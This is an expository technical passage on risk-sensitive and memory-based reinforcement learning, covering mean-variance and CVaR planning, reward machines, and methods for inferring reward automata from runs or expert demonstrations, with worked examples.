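*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) studies agents that must keep their mean return above one limit and its variance below another, over fixed-length, undiscounted runs. It compares policies that use only the state and the time step, policies that also use the total reward so far, and policies that use the full history.

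The total can help because the agent can use later rewards to offset earlier luck, as in the variance penalty example.

Randomising can help too. Suppose the variance of the reward may be at most ½, and the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a risky action whose reward has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A deterministic agent has to take the certain 0. If the agent instead takes the risky action with probability ¼, its reward has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of about 0.44, which is within the limit.

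A deterministic policy can do better with the full history than with the total alone, because the history can serve as a source of randomness. For example, if the environment passes through one of two otherwise equivalent states at random, the agent can take the risky action only after one of them. If the agent can randomise its own actions, the full history has no advantage over the total, as Lepel and Barakat's result from an earlier section also implies.

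### Why a table of totals gives a pseudopolynomial algorithm

Even with the right memory, finding the policy can be hard. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this with a version of the subset sum problem, in which the task is to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. (The single-run problem in an earlier section is NP-hard for a similar reason.)

In their environment, half of all runs end immediately with a total of 0. The other runs pass through one state for each number r, where the agent chooses a reward of r or −r. The variance is zero only if these runs also always total 0, which requires splitting the numbers into two groups with equal sums. With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 10, the agent can add 3 and 10 and subtract 5 and 8. If the last number is 12 instead, no split works. Deciding whether any policy has zero variance is therefore NP-hard.

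The proof relies on large numbers. If rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, a run of T steps has at most 2KT + 1 possible totals, and a table over states and totals has |S|(2KT + 1) entries. The table's size is polynomial in K, but the length of the problem's description depends on the number of digits in K. Raising K from 10 to 10 million adds only six digits, but it increases the number of totals in the earlier example from 2,001 to two billion. Methods that fill in such a table are typically pseudopolynomial, meaning that their running time is polynomial in the numbers themselves but not in their number of digits. They work well when rewards are small whole numbers but are impractical when each reward has thirty digits.

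The problem is harder when the agent can't use the total. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is then NP-hard even if every reward is −1, 0 or 1. Their environment encodes a logic puzzle with clauses such as "x or not y or z". A run starts at a random clause, and the agent picks one of its three terms. It receives −1 if the term contains "not" and 1 otherwise, then moves to a state for that variable, where it chooses a final reward of 1 or −1. Some runs skip these steps and end with 0, so the variance is zero only if the two rewards cancel in every other run.

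An agent that remembers the first reward chooses the opposite. An agent without memory must choose one final reward for each variable, which amounts to setting the variable to true or false. It succeeds only if these choices make at least one term true in every clause. Finding such choices is the satisfiability problem 3SAT, a standard hard problem, so a smaller state space can make planning harder.

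For the full problem, Mannor and Tsitsiklis use linear programming, which optimizes a linear objective under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of state, total and action at each step. The averages of G and G² are linear in these probabilities, but the variance is not. If the mean is fixed at λ, though, the variance is at most v exactly when the average of G² is at most v + λ², which is a linear constraint. Their approximation algorithm therefore tries a grid of means and solves one linear program for each. They found no exact pseudopolynomial algorithm for a general limit on variance.

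The designer must first round any rewards that aren't whole numbers. Rounding each reward down to a multiple of δ changes the total by at most Tδ and the average of G² by at most 2KT²δ. With K = 10 and T = 100, keeping the error in the average of G² below 1 requires δ = 0.000005, which gives about 400 million possible totals.

### One transition updates every memory value

With four actions, the example with two million pairs has about eight million combinations of a pair and an action. An agent that treated these as unrelated would have to try each one many times. But the memory value doesn't affect the probability of moving from s to s', so each observation of one of the 4,000 combinations of an original state and an action can be used for all 2,001 totals.

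*Reward Machines* uses this fact in a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real step, CRM also learns from what would have happened in every other memory state, as the learning method for counters in an earlier section does. Suppose the coffee robot enters the office while the machine is "idle" and receives no reward. From the same step, CRM also learns that entering the office while "waiting" would have earned a reward of 1 and changed the machine to "idle". Ordinary Q-learning on the product makes no use of this structure, as *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) points out.

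The invented experiences don't bias learning, because T(s' | s, a) doesn't depend on the memory state and so each experience occurs with the correct probability. The usual proof that Q-learning converges therefore still applies. The method works with any off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions its current policy wouldn't have chosen. The stock editing in Pong relies on the same idea.

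CRM needs less data but more computation. It makes one update per memory value for each real step, so a machine with three states triples the number of updates, and a stock with 2,001 values multiplies it by 2,001. The agent must also observe the events or rewards that change the memory, so that it can calculate how each memory value would have changed.

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) gives guarantees for agents that know this structure. It builds on 2023 work by Bourel and colleagues, the first to study regret for reward machines under the long-run average reward. Its algorithm, UCRL-PRM, estimates a model of the environment and acts on the most favourable model consistent with its data. The algorithm also handles machines whose transitions are random.

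Regret bounds of this type usually depend on the diameter, the longest average time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the fastest route. The product can have a much larger diameter than the original environment. For example, if a task cycles through twenty stages, an agent that has just completed one stage may have to go through the other nineteen before returning to it. For deterministic machines, *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* replaces the product's diameter with a smaller quantity that accounts for which machine transitions are possible. In some environments, this quantity is smaller than the diameter by a factor proportional to the number of machine states. The paper also proves the first lower bound on regret for this setting.

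### How much data a small risk level requires

For CVaR, the risk level τ affects the amount of data more than the size of the stock does. Chávez and Li assume that the agent can sample next states for any state and action at each of T steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. To find the best CVaR to within ε, with a failure probability of at most δ, it is enough for the agent to draw

n = O( T³/(τ²ε²) × log(T|S||A|/(δτε)) )

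samples for each combination of step, state and action. With τ = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and the bound matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. With τ = 0.05, the main term is 400 times larger, and with τ = 0.01 it is 10,000 times larger.

The accumulated cost is continuous, but it affects the bound only through the logarithm. Chávez and Li place a fine grid over the possible costs and require accurate estimates at every grid point, using the same samples for all of them. More points mean more chances for an estimate to be wrong, but the number of samples only has to grow logarithmically with the number of points to compensate. Replacing a thousand grid points with a million at most doubles the logarithm.

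The factor 1/τ² arises because CVaR multiplies errors in the average excess over the target by 1/τ, as in the earlier grid search over targets, and offsetting this takes 1/τ² times as many samples. The agent may not need that many. If it only has to estimate the CVaR of one fixed policy from n complete runs, about τn of those runs belong to the worst fraction, so the error shrinks as 1/√(τn) and the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows only as 1/τ.

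Both rates appear in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026). After each run, the agent learns whether a person prefers that run to a fixed reference run, but it never receives a numerical reward. An adversary may reverse up to C of these answers. The agent estimates a reward function from the answers and uses the estimated rewards to update its stock, so the memory update also has to be learned.

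If the agent knows the transition probabilities and nobody tampers with the answers, its regret over K runs grows as √(K/τ), so it needs a number of runs proportional to 1/τ to bring the average regret per run down to a given level. If it also has to learn the transition probabilities, the bound gains a term that grows as (√K)/τ, and the number of runs becomes proportional to 1/τ². Tampering adds a term proportional to C/τ, because CVaR can give a single run a weight of up to 1/τ. These are all upper bounds, so they don't prove that learning the transition probabilities requires more runs.

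Other risk measures can require far more data. An earlier section described an adversary who may change the distribution of the total cost by up to a distance ρ. Chávez and Li prove a general bound that depends on how strongly the distance measure penalises making a rare outcome much more likely. For the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability, the bound grows as T⁵ρ²/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises large increases much less, it grows exponentially in Tρ/ε. A weak penalty lets the adversary put a lot of probability on outcomes that the agent has hardly ever seen.

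### Rewards that arrive before the end

The number of samples also depends on when the agent gets its feedback. In Bäuerle and Ott's construction for CVaR, it receives nothing until the end of the run and then pays for its shortfall. In an endless run, the payment never arrives. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, show that this also causes trouble for planning. Write z for the stock, which starts at minus the target. The value of a pair then has to satisfy

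V(s, z) = maxₐ γ E[V(s', (z + r)/γ)].

Both the correct values and V = 0 everywhere satisfy this equation. Programs usually start with all values at zero, and updates then never change them, so every action looks equally good. Starting from other bounded values doesn't help, because repeated updates shrink them towards zero. The correct values are unbounded, since a very negative stock means a very large shortfall. Bäuerle and Ott's method therefore has to start from a function in a restricted class of unbounded functions, and it is unclear how to keep a neural network within this class.

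The solution is to pay the telescoping reward from the second section with the hinge function f(z) = min(z, 0). At each step, the agent receives

min(z + r, 0) − min(z, 0).

Muni and colleagues illustrate this with a run in which γ = ½, the target is 0, and the rewards are 1, −3 and 1, followed by zeros forever.

| Step | Original reward | Stock before the step | Telescoping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
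| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The first reward adds nothing because the agent is already on target. The loss of 3 counts as only 1 because the agent has a surplus of 2, and the last reward of 1 makes up part of the shortfall. The discounted sum of the telescoping rewards is −½ + ¼ = −¼. The original return is 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −¼, so the agent's total penalty equals its shortfall.

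The new values equal the old ones minus min(z, 0), which keeps them bounded. If rewards are at most r_max in absolute value, the new values are at most r_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value. Muni and colleagues prove that each round of updates multiplies the largest difference between any two bounded value functions by at most γ (a contraction). Planning can therefore start from any bounded values, including zero, and converge to the correct ones. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the largest error by a factor of about 100.

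The feedback can still be late. For example, if all rewards are penalties and the target is −50, the stock starts at 50, and the agent receives 0 until its discounted penalties add up to more than 50. But the Q-learning algorithm of Muni and colleagues uses each transition to update all stock values, as CRM does for memory states, so the same step can give useful feedback for lower stocks. They prove that the algorithm converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every original state, even if it doesn't try every action with every stock.

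### Rounding a continuous stock

A table needs a finite number of stock values, so Muni and colleagues first limit the range. No return can be larger than r_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so once the stock passes that limit in either direction, the rest of the run can't take it across zero. They can therefore replace any stock beyond the limit with the limit itself without changing the values, as with the cut-offs for counters in an earlier section.

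Within this range, they round the stock to a grid with spacing Δ after every step. Rounding at step t changes the result by at most γᵗΔ, and these errors add up to at most γΔ/(1 − γ). CVaR divides this by τ, so the final error is at most

γΔ / ((1 − γ)τ).

The proof of the bound covers only rewards that are never positive. This isn't a serious restriction because, in an endless run, subtracting a constant from every reward lowers all returns by the same amount.

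Their experiments use γ = 0.9 and 5,000 stock values between −110 and 110, so the spacing is about 0.044. The error is then at most 0.4 for τ = 1, about 8 for τ = 0.05 and about 40 for τ = 0.01. All returns lie between −100 and 0, so a bound of 40 is very weak. To guarantee an error of at most 1 for τ = 0.01, the grid would need about 180,000 stock values.

The designer can measure the error more precisely by planning twice. Rounding the stock down gives a lower bound on the best CVaR, and rounding it up gives an upper bound. The policy found by rounding down is also guaranteed to achieve at least the lower bound. In the experiments, the gap between the two bounds closed as the grid became finer.

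### Results on a small grid

Muni and colleagues tested the method on a 4×5 grid where a robot has to reach a goal without driving into craters. Each ordinary step carries a penalty of 1, and each step in a crater carries a penalty of 10. The robot moves in the intended direction only 75% of the time. They compared a policy planned from a known model, a policy learned by Q-learning, and a policy that maximises average return, using 10,000 test runs for each risk level.

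At low risk levels, both CVaR methods had a better CVaR than the policy optimized for the average. As τ fell, the robot had fewer runs with heavy losses and entered fewer craters. Planning and Q-learning gave matching results at most risk levels, but differed slightly for τ between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes from a corridor along the bottom to a longer, safer path. As with other stock-based methods, one round of training covered all risk levels.

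Muni and colleagues didn't train an agent on the delayed rewards, so their tests don't show how much faster the new rewards make learning. The grid has only 20 cells, but the agent's table needs 400,000 values (20 cells × 5,000 stock levels × 4 actions), compared with 80 for an agent without a stock. They suggest replacing the table with a neural network that takes the stock as a continuous input, but they haven't tested this.

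## Can the needed memory be learned from demonstrations and rewards?

So far the designer has known what the memory must record and has written its update rule. When nobody knows that rule, the agent sees states, events and rewards but not the automaton that links them, so it has to infer the automaton from its own runs or from an expert's behaviour.

A slot machine with several arms makes a good small example. In one test by Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, it pays out when the agent plays arm 3 twice in a row and then arm 2. Call these arms a and b, and ignore the others. Suppose the agent has recorded three short runs:

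| Plays | Rewards |
|---|---|
| b | 0 |
| a, b | 0, 0 |
| a, a, b | 0, 0, 1 |

### How the agent can tell that it needs memory

The slot machine has only one state, so a Markov reward without randomness would give action b the same reward every time. But b earned 0 in two runs and 1 in the third, so the reward must depend on the past.

An agent that ignores this does badly. If it plays a and b at random, b gives a reward about a quarter of the time and a never does. The agent therefore estimates that b is the better arm, plays it forever and gets no reward. Repeating a, a, b would give a reward of 1 every three steps.

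If rewards can be random, a single conflict doesn't show that the reward depends on the past, because b might be rewarded a quarter of the time whatever came before. The agent then has to compare b's average reward after different pasts, which takes many more runs. Gaon and Brafman assume that rewards aren't random and leave the random case to future work.

### Asking about particular histories

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L* learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether given histories end with a reward and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample. Gaon and Brafman's agent has no teacher, so it answers the first kind of question by trying to reproduce the history. In place of the second, it keeps a proposed automaton until some run contradicts it.

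L* treats two histories as the same memory state until it finds a continuation that earns a reward after one but not the other. At first it has one state and predicts no rewards, which the run a, a, b contradicts. L* then finds that playing a, b earns a reward after a but not at the start, so "a" becomes a separate state. Repeating this gives four states:

| History | Rewarded now? | Rewarded after b? | Rewarded after a, b? |
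|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no | no |
| a | no | no | yes |
| a, a | no | yes | yes |
| a, a, b | yes | no | no |

Each remaining history behaves like one of these. For example, a, a, a behaves like a, a. A reward machine needs only three states because it gives rewards on transitions and returns to its initial state after each reward.

The number of questions grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton. Gaon and Brafman prove that their method converges to an optimal policy if a finite automaton generates the rewards, the agent keeps exploring, and the learning algorithm they combine it with converges to an optimal policy when rewards are Markov.

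### Merging histories that look alike

State merging works from recorded runs, without queries. It starts with a tree that has a separate state for every recorded history, including the beginnings of runs, then tries to merge pairs of states.

Suppose the algorithm merges "nothing" with "a". Playing a then leads back to the same state, so "a, a" has to join them. That puts "a, b" and "a, a, b" in one state, but only the second earned a reward, so the algorithm undoes the merge. It can safely merge "b" with "nothing". However, the three runs also allow it to merge "a, b" with "a", which is wrong because the automaton would then predict a reward for "a, b, a, b". An early mistake like this can distort every later merge. EDSM, the version Gaon and Brafman used, reduces the risk by starting with the merges that have the most evidence.

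On the slot machine, L* did much better than merging because the agent could easily reproduce any sequence of plays. Gaon and Brafman also tested a robot that cleans stains and picks fruit on a 5×5 grid, where only 60% of moves go in the intended direction. In one task, picking fruit earned the extra reward only after the robot had cleaned every stain. With a learning algorithm called R-max, merging led to a decent but suboptimal policy after about 8 million steps, while an agent that already had the correct automaton found the optimal policy in about 2 million. L* made little progress because the robot could rarely reproduce the histories it needed to test. After too many failed attempts at a history, L* recorded "no reward" for it, which could be false.

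In another task, the robot earned the reward for picking fruit immediately after moving right twice. This time L* led to the best policy after about 10 million steps, while merging got stuck on a worse one.

### Finding the smallest machine that fits

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, combine the search for a machine with learning a policy. The agent acts as if its current machine were correct. When a run earns different rewards from those the machine predicts, the agent stores the run and looks for the smallest machine that fits all the stored runs. Here is how this could go in the example:

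| New contradicting run | Smallest machine that fits |
|---|---|
| a, a, b earns 0, 0, 1 | one state: pays for every b |
| a, b earns 0, 0 | two states: pays for b after an even number of a's |
| b earns 0 | three states |

The algorithm finds the smallest machine by encoding whether k states suffice as a logical formula, with a true-or-false variable for each possible transition. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, then runs on the formula, and the algorithm raises k until the solver finds them.

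The preference for small machines forces the algorithm to generalise. A machine with one state per recorded history would also fit, but it would predict nothing about new histories. The three runs still fix only two of the six transitions in a three-state machine, which leaves 3⁴ = 81 ways to fill in the others. Four more runs (a, a, a, b; b, a, b; a, b, a, b; and a, a, b, a, b) rule out all but the correct one.

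Xu and colleagues prove that their method converges to an optimal policy if episodes are long enough. For an office grid with 108 cells, the proof requires episodes of more than 10³² steps, but their experiments on that grid used episodes of 1,000 steps.

The search is also hard. E. Mark Gold's 1978 result on automata implies that deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits a set of runs is NP-complete. The SAT solver was too slow for large problems, so in their experiments Xu and colleagues used a form of state merging, which their convergence proof doesn't cover.

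In a driving task where the agent had to stop at intersections on ordinary roads but not on priority roads, the new method learned the best policy within 100,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learning with a record of which events had occurred earned almost no reward after two million steps. On the office tasks, the new method found the best policies within 150,000 steps, while the same baseline reached 60% of the best average reward in 200,000.

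More recent agents can also infer a reward machine while they learn. In the 2026 paper *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, these agents reached optimal performance in finite environments and good but suboptimal performance in infinite ones.

### Choosing the machine that predicts best

The smallest reward machine that explains the rewards can be useless if the agent can't see the whole state. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, and eating the cookie gives a reward of 1. A machine with one state explains this reward perfectly if it outputs 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie, but it doesn't help the agent remember where the cookie is.

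They therefore look for the machine that best predicts the next event. For each memory state and current event, they count how many different events came next in the data. A machine's score is the sum of the logarithms of these counts over all steps, and lower is better.

In the slot machine runs, treat a paid b and an unpaid b as different events. Without memory, the agent has seen three possible events after a: another a, an unpaid b and a paid b. There are three such predictions to make, so the score is 3 log 3 ≈ 3.30. A machine that distinguishes one a from two has seen two possible events after the first a and only one after the second. Its score is 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39. (The first play of each run adds the same amount to both scores.)

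Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect if its state and the current observation predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. The best policy based on a perfect machine is optimal among all policies. Given suitable event detectors, a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. But it may store more information than the agent needs. In the cookie task, perfect prediction takes four memory states, although three are enough for the best policy.

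They tested the method on the cookie task and on two others with the same rooms. In one, a symbol indicated where the agent had to go, and in the other, the agent had to fetch keys to open two doors. The agents explored at random for 200,000 steps before choosing their first machine, which could have up to ten states. They learned an optimal policy in the cookie task and a nearly optimal one in the symbol task. The key task was harder, and only the version that shared experience between memory states did well. Agents with recurrent neural networks made little progress on any task.

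The score can miss useful memories because it counts which events are possible and ignores how likely they are. Suppose a button switches off a force that usually pushes the agent away from the cookie. The agent should remember whether it has pressed the button, but pressing it doesn't change which events are possible, so recording the press doesn't improve the score.

### Missing runs and wrong records

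All these methods depend on the agent having seen the relevant histories. An agent that chooses among four arms at random plays a given sequence of ten in only about one attempt in a million. Until it plays the rewarded sequence, a machine that never gives a reward fits all the agent's data. Gaon and Brafman point out that learning can make this worse, because an agent that has found one reward tends to repeat the same path and so collects few of the other histories that would show what the reward depends on.

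Errors in the data cause the opposite problem, because the learner adds memory to explain them. Suppose the learner has found the correct three-state machine from the seven runs above, and a sensor then records an eighth run, a, a, b, as a, b, b. No three-state machine fits both the first seven runs and a reward for a, b, b, so the learner adds a fourth state that corresponds to nothing in the task.

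*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) warns that if the agent's assumptions about which events occur where remain wrong, there may be no reward machine that fits, and the search can produce arbitrarily large machines.

One remedy is to work with probabilities instead of requiring a perfect fit, as Parac and colleagues do for unreliable event detectors. Bayesian methods can also keep several candidate machines and weight them by the evidence. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) describes several such methods, including one that infers reward machines from expert behaviour, but notes that that method has no guarantee that the data can identify the right machine.

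### Learning from an expert without seeing rewards

An expert's behaviour can reveal a task even if the learner never sees a reward. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues search a large pool of candidate rules for the one that is most probable given the demonstrations. Each run either satisfies or violates a rule, such as "visit the charger before the office".

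A rule gains support if the expert follows it much more often than chance would explain. If random movement satisfies the charger rule in 5% of runs, ten demonstrations that all satisfy it are strong evidence for it. A rule such as "stay on the map" gains no support because every run satisfies it.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) later reduced the running time of this approach from exponential to polynomial in episode length. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) broke the problem into a series of searches for a small automaton that fits labelled examples, so it could handle much larger sets of possible rules.

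*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) recovers a whole reward machine from an expert's policy. The learner sees the states, the events and the probability of each action after each sequence of events. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must lead to different memory states. The learner collects these pairs of histories, and a SAT solver finds the smallest machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different memory states. A separate step then finds rewards that make the expert's policy optimal.

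Their expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so it sometimes takes worse actions, and its action probabilities reveal how much it expects to gain from each action. With their settings (γ = 0.9 and a weight of 1 on the bonus), an expert on the slot machine would play a with probability 0.56 at the start, 0.66 after one a and 0.41 after two. The learner can tell from these differences that there are three memory states. A deterministic expert would demonstrate only the repeating sequence a, a, b.

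### Which machines can behaviour tell apart?

Demonstrations can't be used to distinguish two machines that lead to the same behaviour. For example, adding 5 to every reward in an endless discounted task doesn't change what the expert does. Shehab and colleagues call such machines policy-equivalent and aim to recover only a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

In one of their tasks, a robot stacks blocks and should reach arrangement a and then b without passing through d. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at every step forever, whatever it does. If it passes through d, it gets a small immediate reward and then nothing. In both cases its later actions make no difference, so the expert acts at random, and the learner can't tell success from failure. More than 1,000 machines with four memory states fit this behaviour, and so does one with three. A designer who reuses such a machine in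 another environment can't rely on it to treat d as a failure.

Longer histories can separate machines that look the same over short ones. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length

|S| × u²

are always enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper bound on the number of memory states. To see why, imagine running the true machine and a candidate side by side. There are at most |S| × u² combinations of an environment state and the two memory states. A longer history must repeat a combination, and the learner can cut out the loop between the repeats without changing where the history ends. Any difference between the machines therefore also shows up in a shorter history.

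Histories much shorter than the bound often work. For a robot that patrols four rooms on a 4×4 grid, the bound is 16 × 4² = 256, but histories of length 6 were enough. The solver found six machines, which differed only in the names of their memory states. With a hallway between the rooms, the robot took longer to reach each new stage, and the learner used histories of length 9.

The proof assumes that the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities. With a limited number of demonstrations, the learner has to estimate them, and a small estimation error could look like a real difference between two memory states.

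### Learning the events too

Most of these methods assume that someone has already defined events such as "entered room A". *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this assumption. The learner is given only the grid cells and the expert's policy, and must infer both which cells count as the same event and how the memory changes.

This requires far more data. On the patrol task, histories up to length 9 gave 414 million pairs that had to lead to different memory states, and storing them took about 25 gigabytes. The learner therefore chooses which histories to query. It looks for pairs that about half of the remaining candidate machines assign to the same memory state. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, those machines are wrong.

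In the patrol task, histories of length 6 left 1,152 candidates, of which 36 were the correct answer under different names. Five perfect halvings would have been enough to isolate those 36, but real queries are less efficient because a pair of histories rules out nothing if the expert acts the same way after both. Using histories up to length 13, 96.6% of trials found the correct answer. The learner stored about 292,000 pairs instead of 414 million and took about half the time. With random queries, an average of 378 candidates remained.

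The learner must be able to query how the expert would act after any history, which is easy with a simulated expert but harder with a person.

### Memory without an automaton

An agent can also learn its memory without ever building a machine that people can read. Kar and colleagues use one neural network to choose the next memory value at random and another to choose an action based on that value. They train both with the same signal. After each run, the algorithm adjusts the networks in the direction

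Σₜ (rewards from step t onward) × ∇ log Pr(mₜ, aₜ | mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where m is the memory value, a the action and o the observation. In effect, choosing what to remember becomes another action. If the slot machine agent happens to move to a new memory value after its second a, then plays b and gets paid, it becomes more likely to do the same next time.

Toro Icarte and colleagues rejected ranking machines by the reward they lead to, because they would have had to find the best policy for every candidate. Kar and colleagues avoid this search by improving the memory and the policy together, in small steps. They argue that predicting observations is only an intermediate goal and can require more memory than the task does.

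They compared their method with two others that have memories of similar size and train them to make predictions. The five test tasks included mazes where different places look the same, a medical treatment problem with hidden drug resistance, and balancing a pole using only velocities. Over ten training runs of a million steps each, their method had the highest median of the runs' best scores in every task.

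Performance fluctuated a lot during training, especially in the mazes. The proof guarantees convergence only to points where the gradient is close to zero, which may not be the best policies. Rare rewards are a problem here too, because a run that earns no reward gives a gradient estimate of zero. Kar and colleagues didn't compare their method with learned reward machines, so it is unclear which would do better on the same task.

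### Drafting the machine from a description

If someone can describe the task in words, a language model can draft the automaton. *ARM-FM* (2025) generates reward machines with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. *RM-VLM* (2026) starts from a natural-language description and links the machine to what the agent sees in images. A description can mention a rare event that the agent might not encounter in millions of steps.

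But the draft can be wrong. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires the learned machine to fit both the recorded runs and the model's draft. For the slot machine, a correct draft would determine the four transitions that the first three runs left undetermined. But "Play a twice, then b" is ambiguous, and the draft might require exactly two plays of a. The run a, a, a, b would then earn a reward that the draft rules out. No machine could fit both, so the learner would have to revise or discard the draft.
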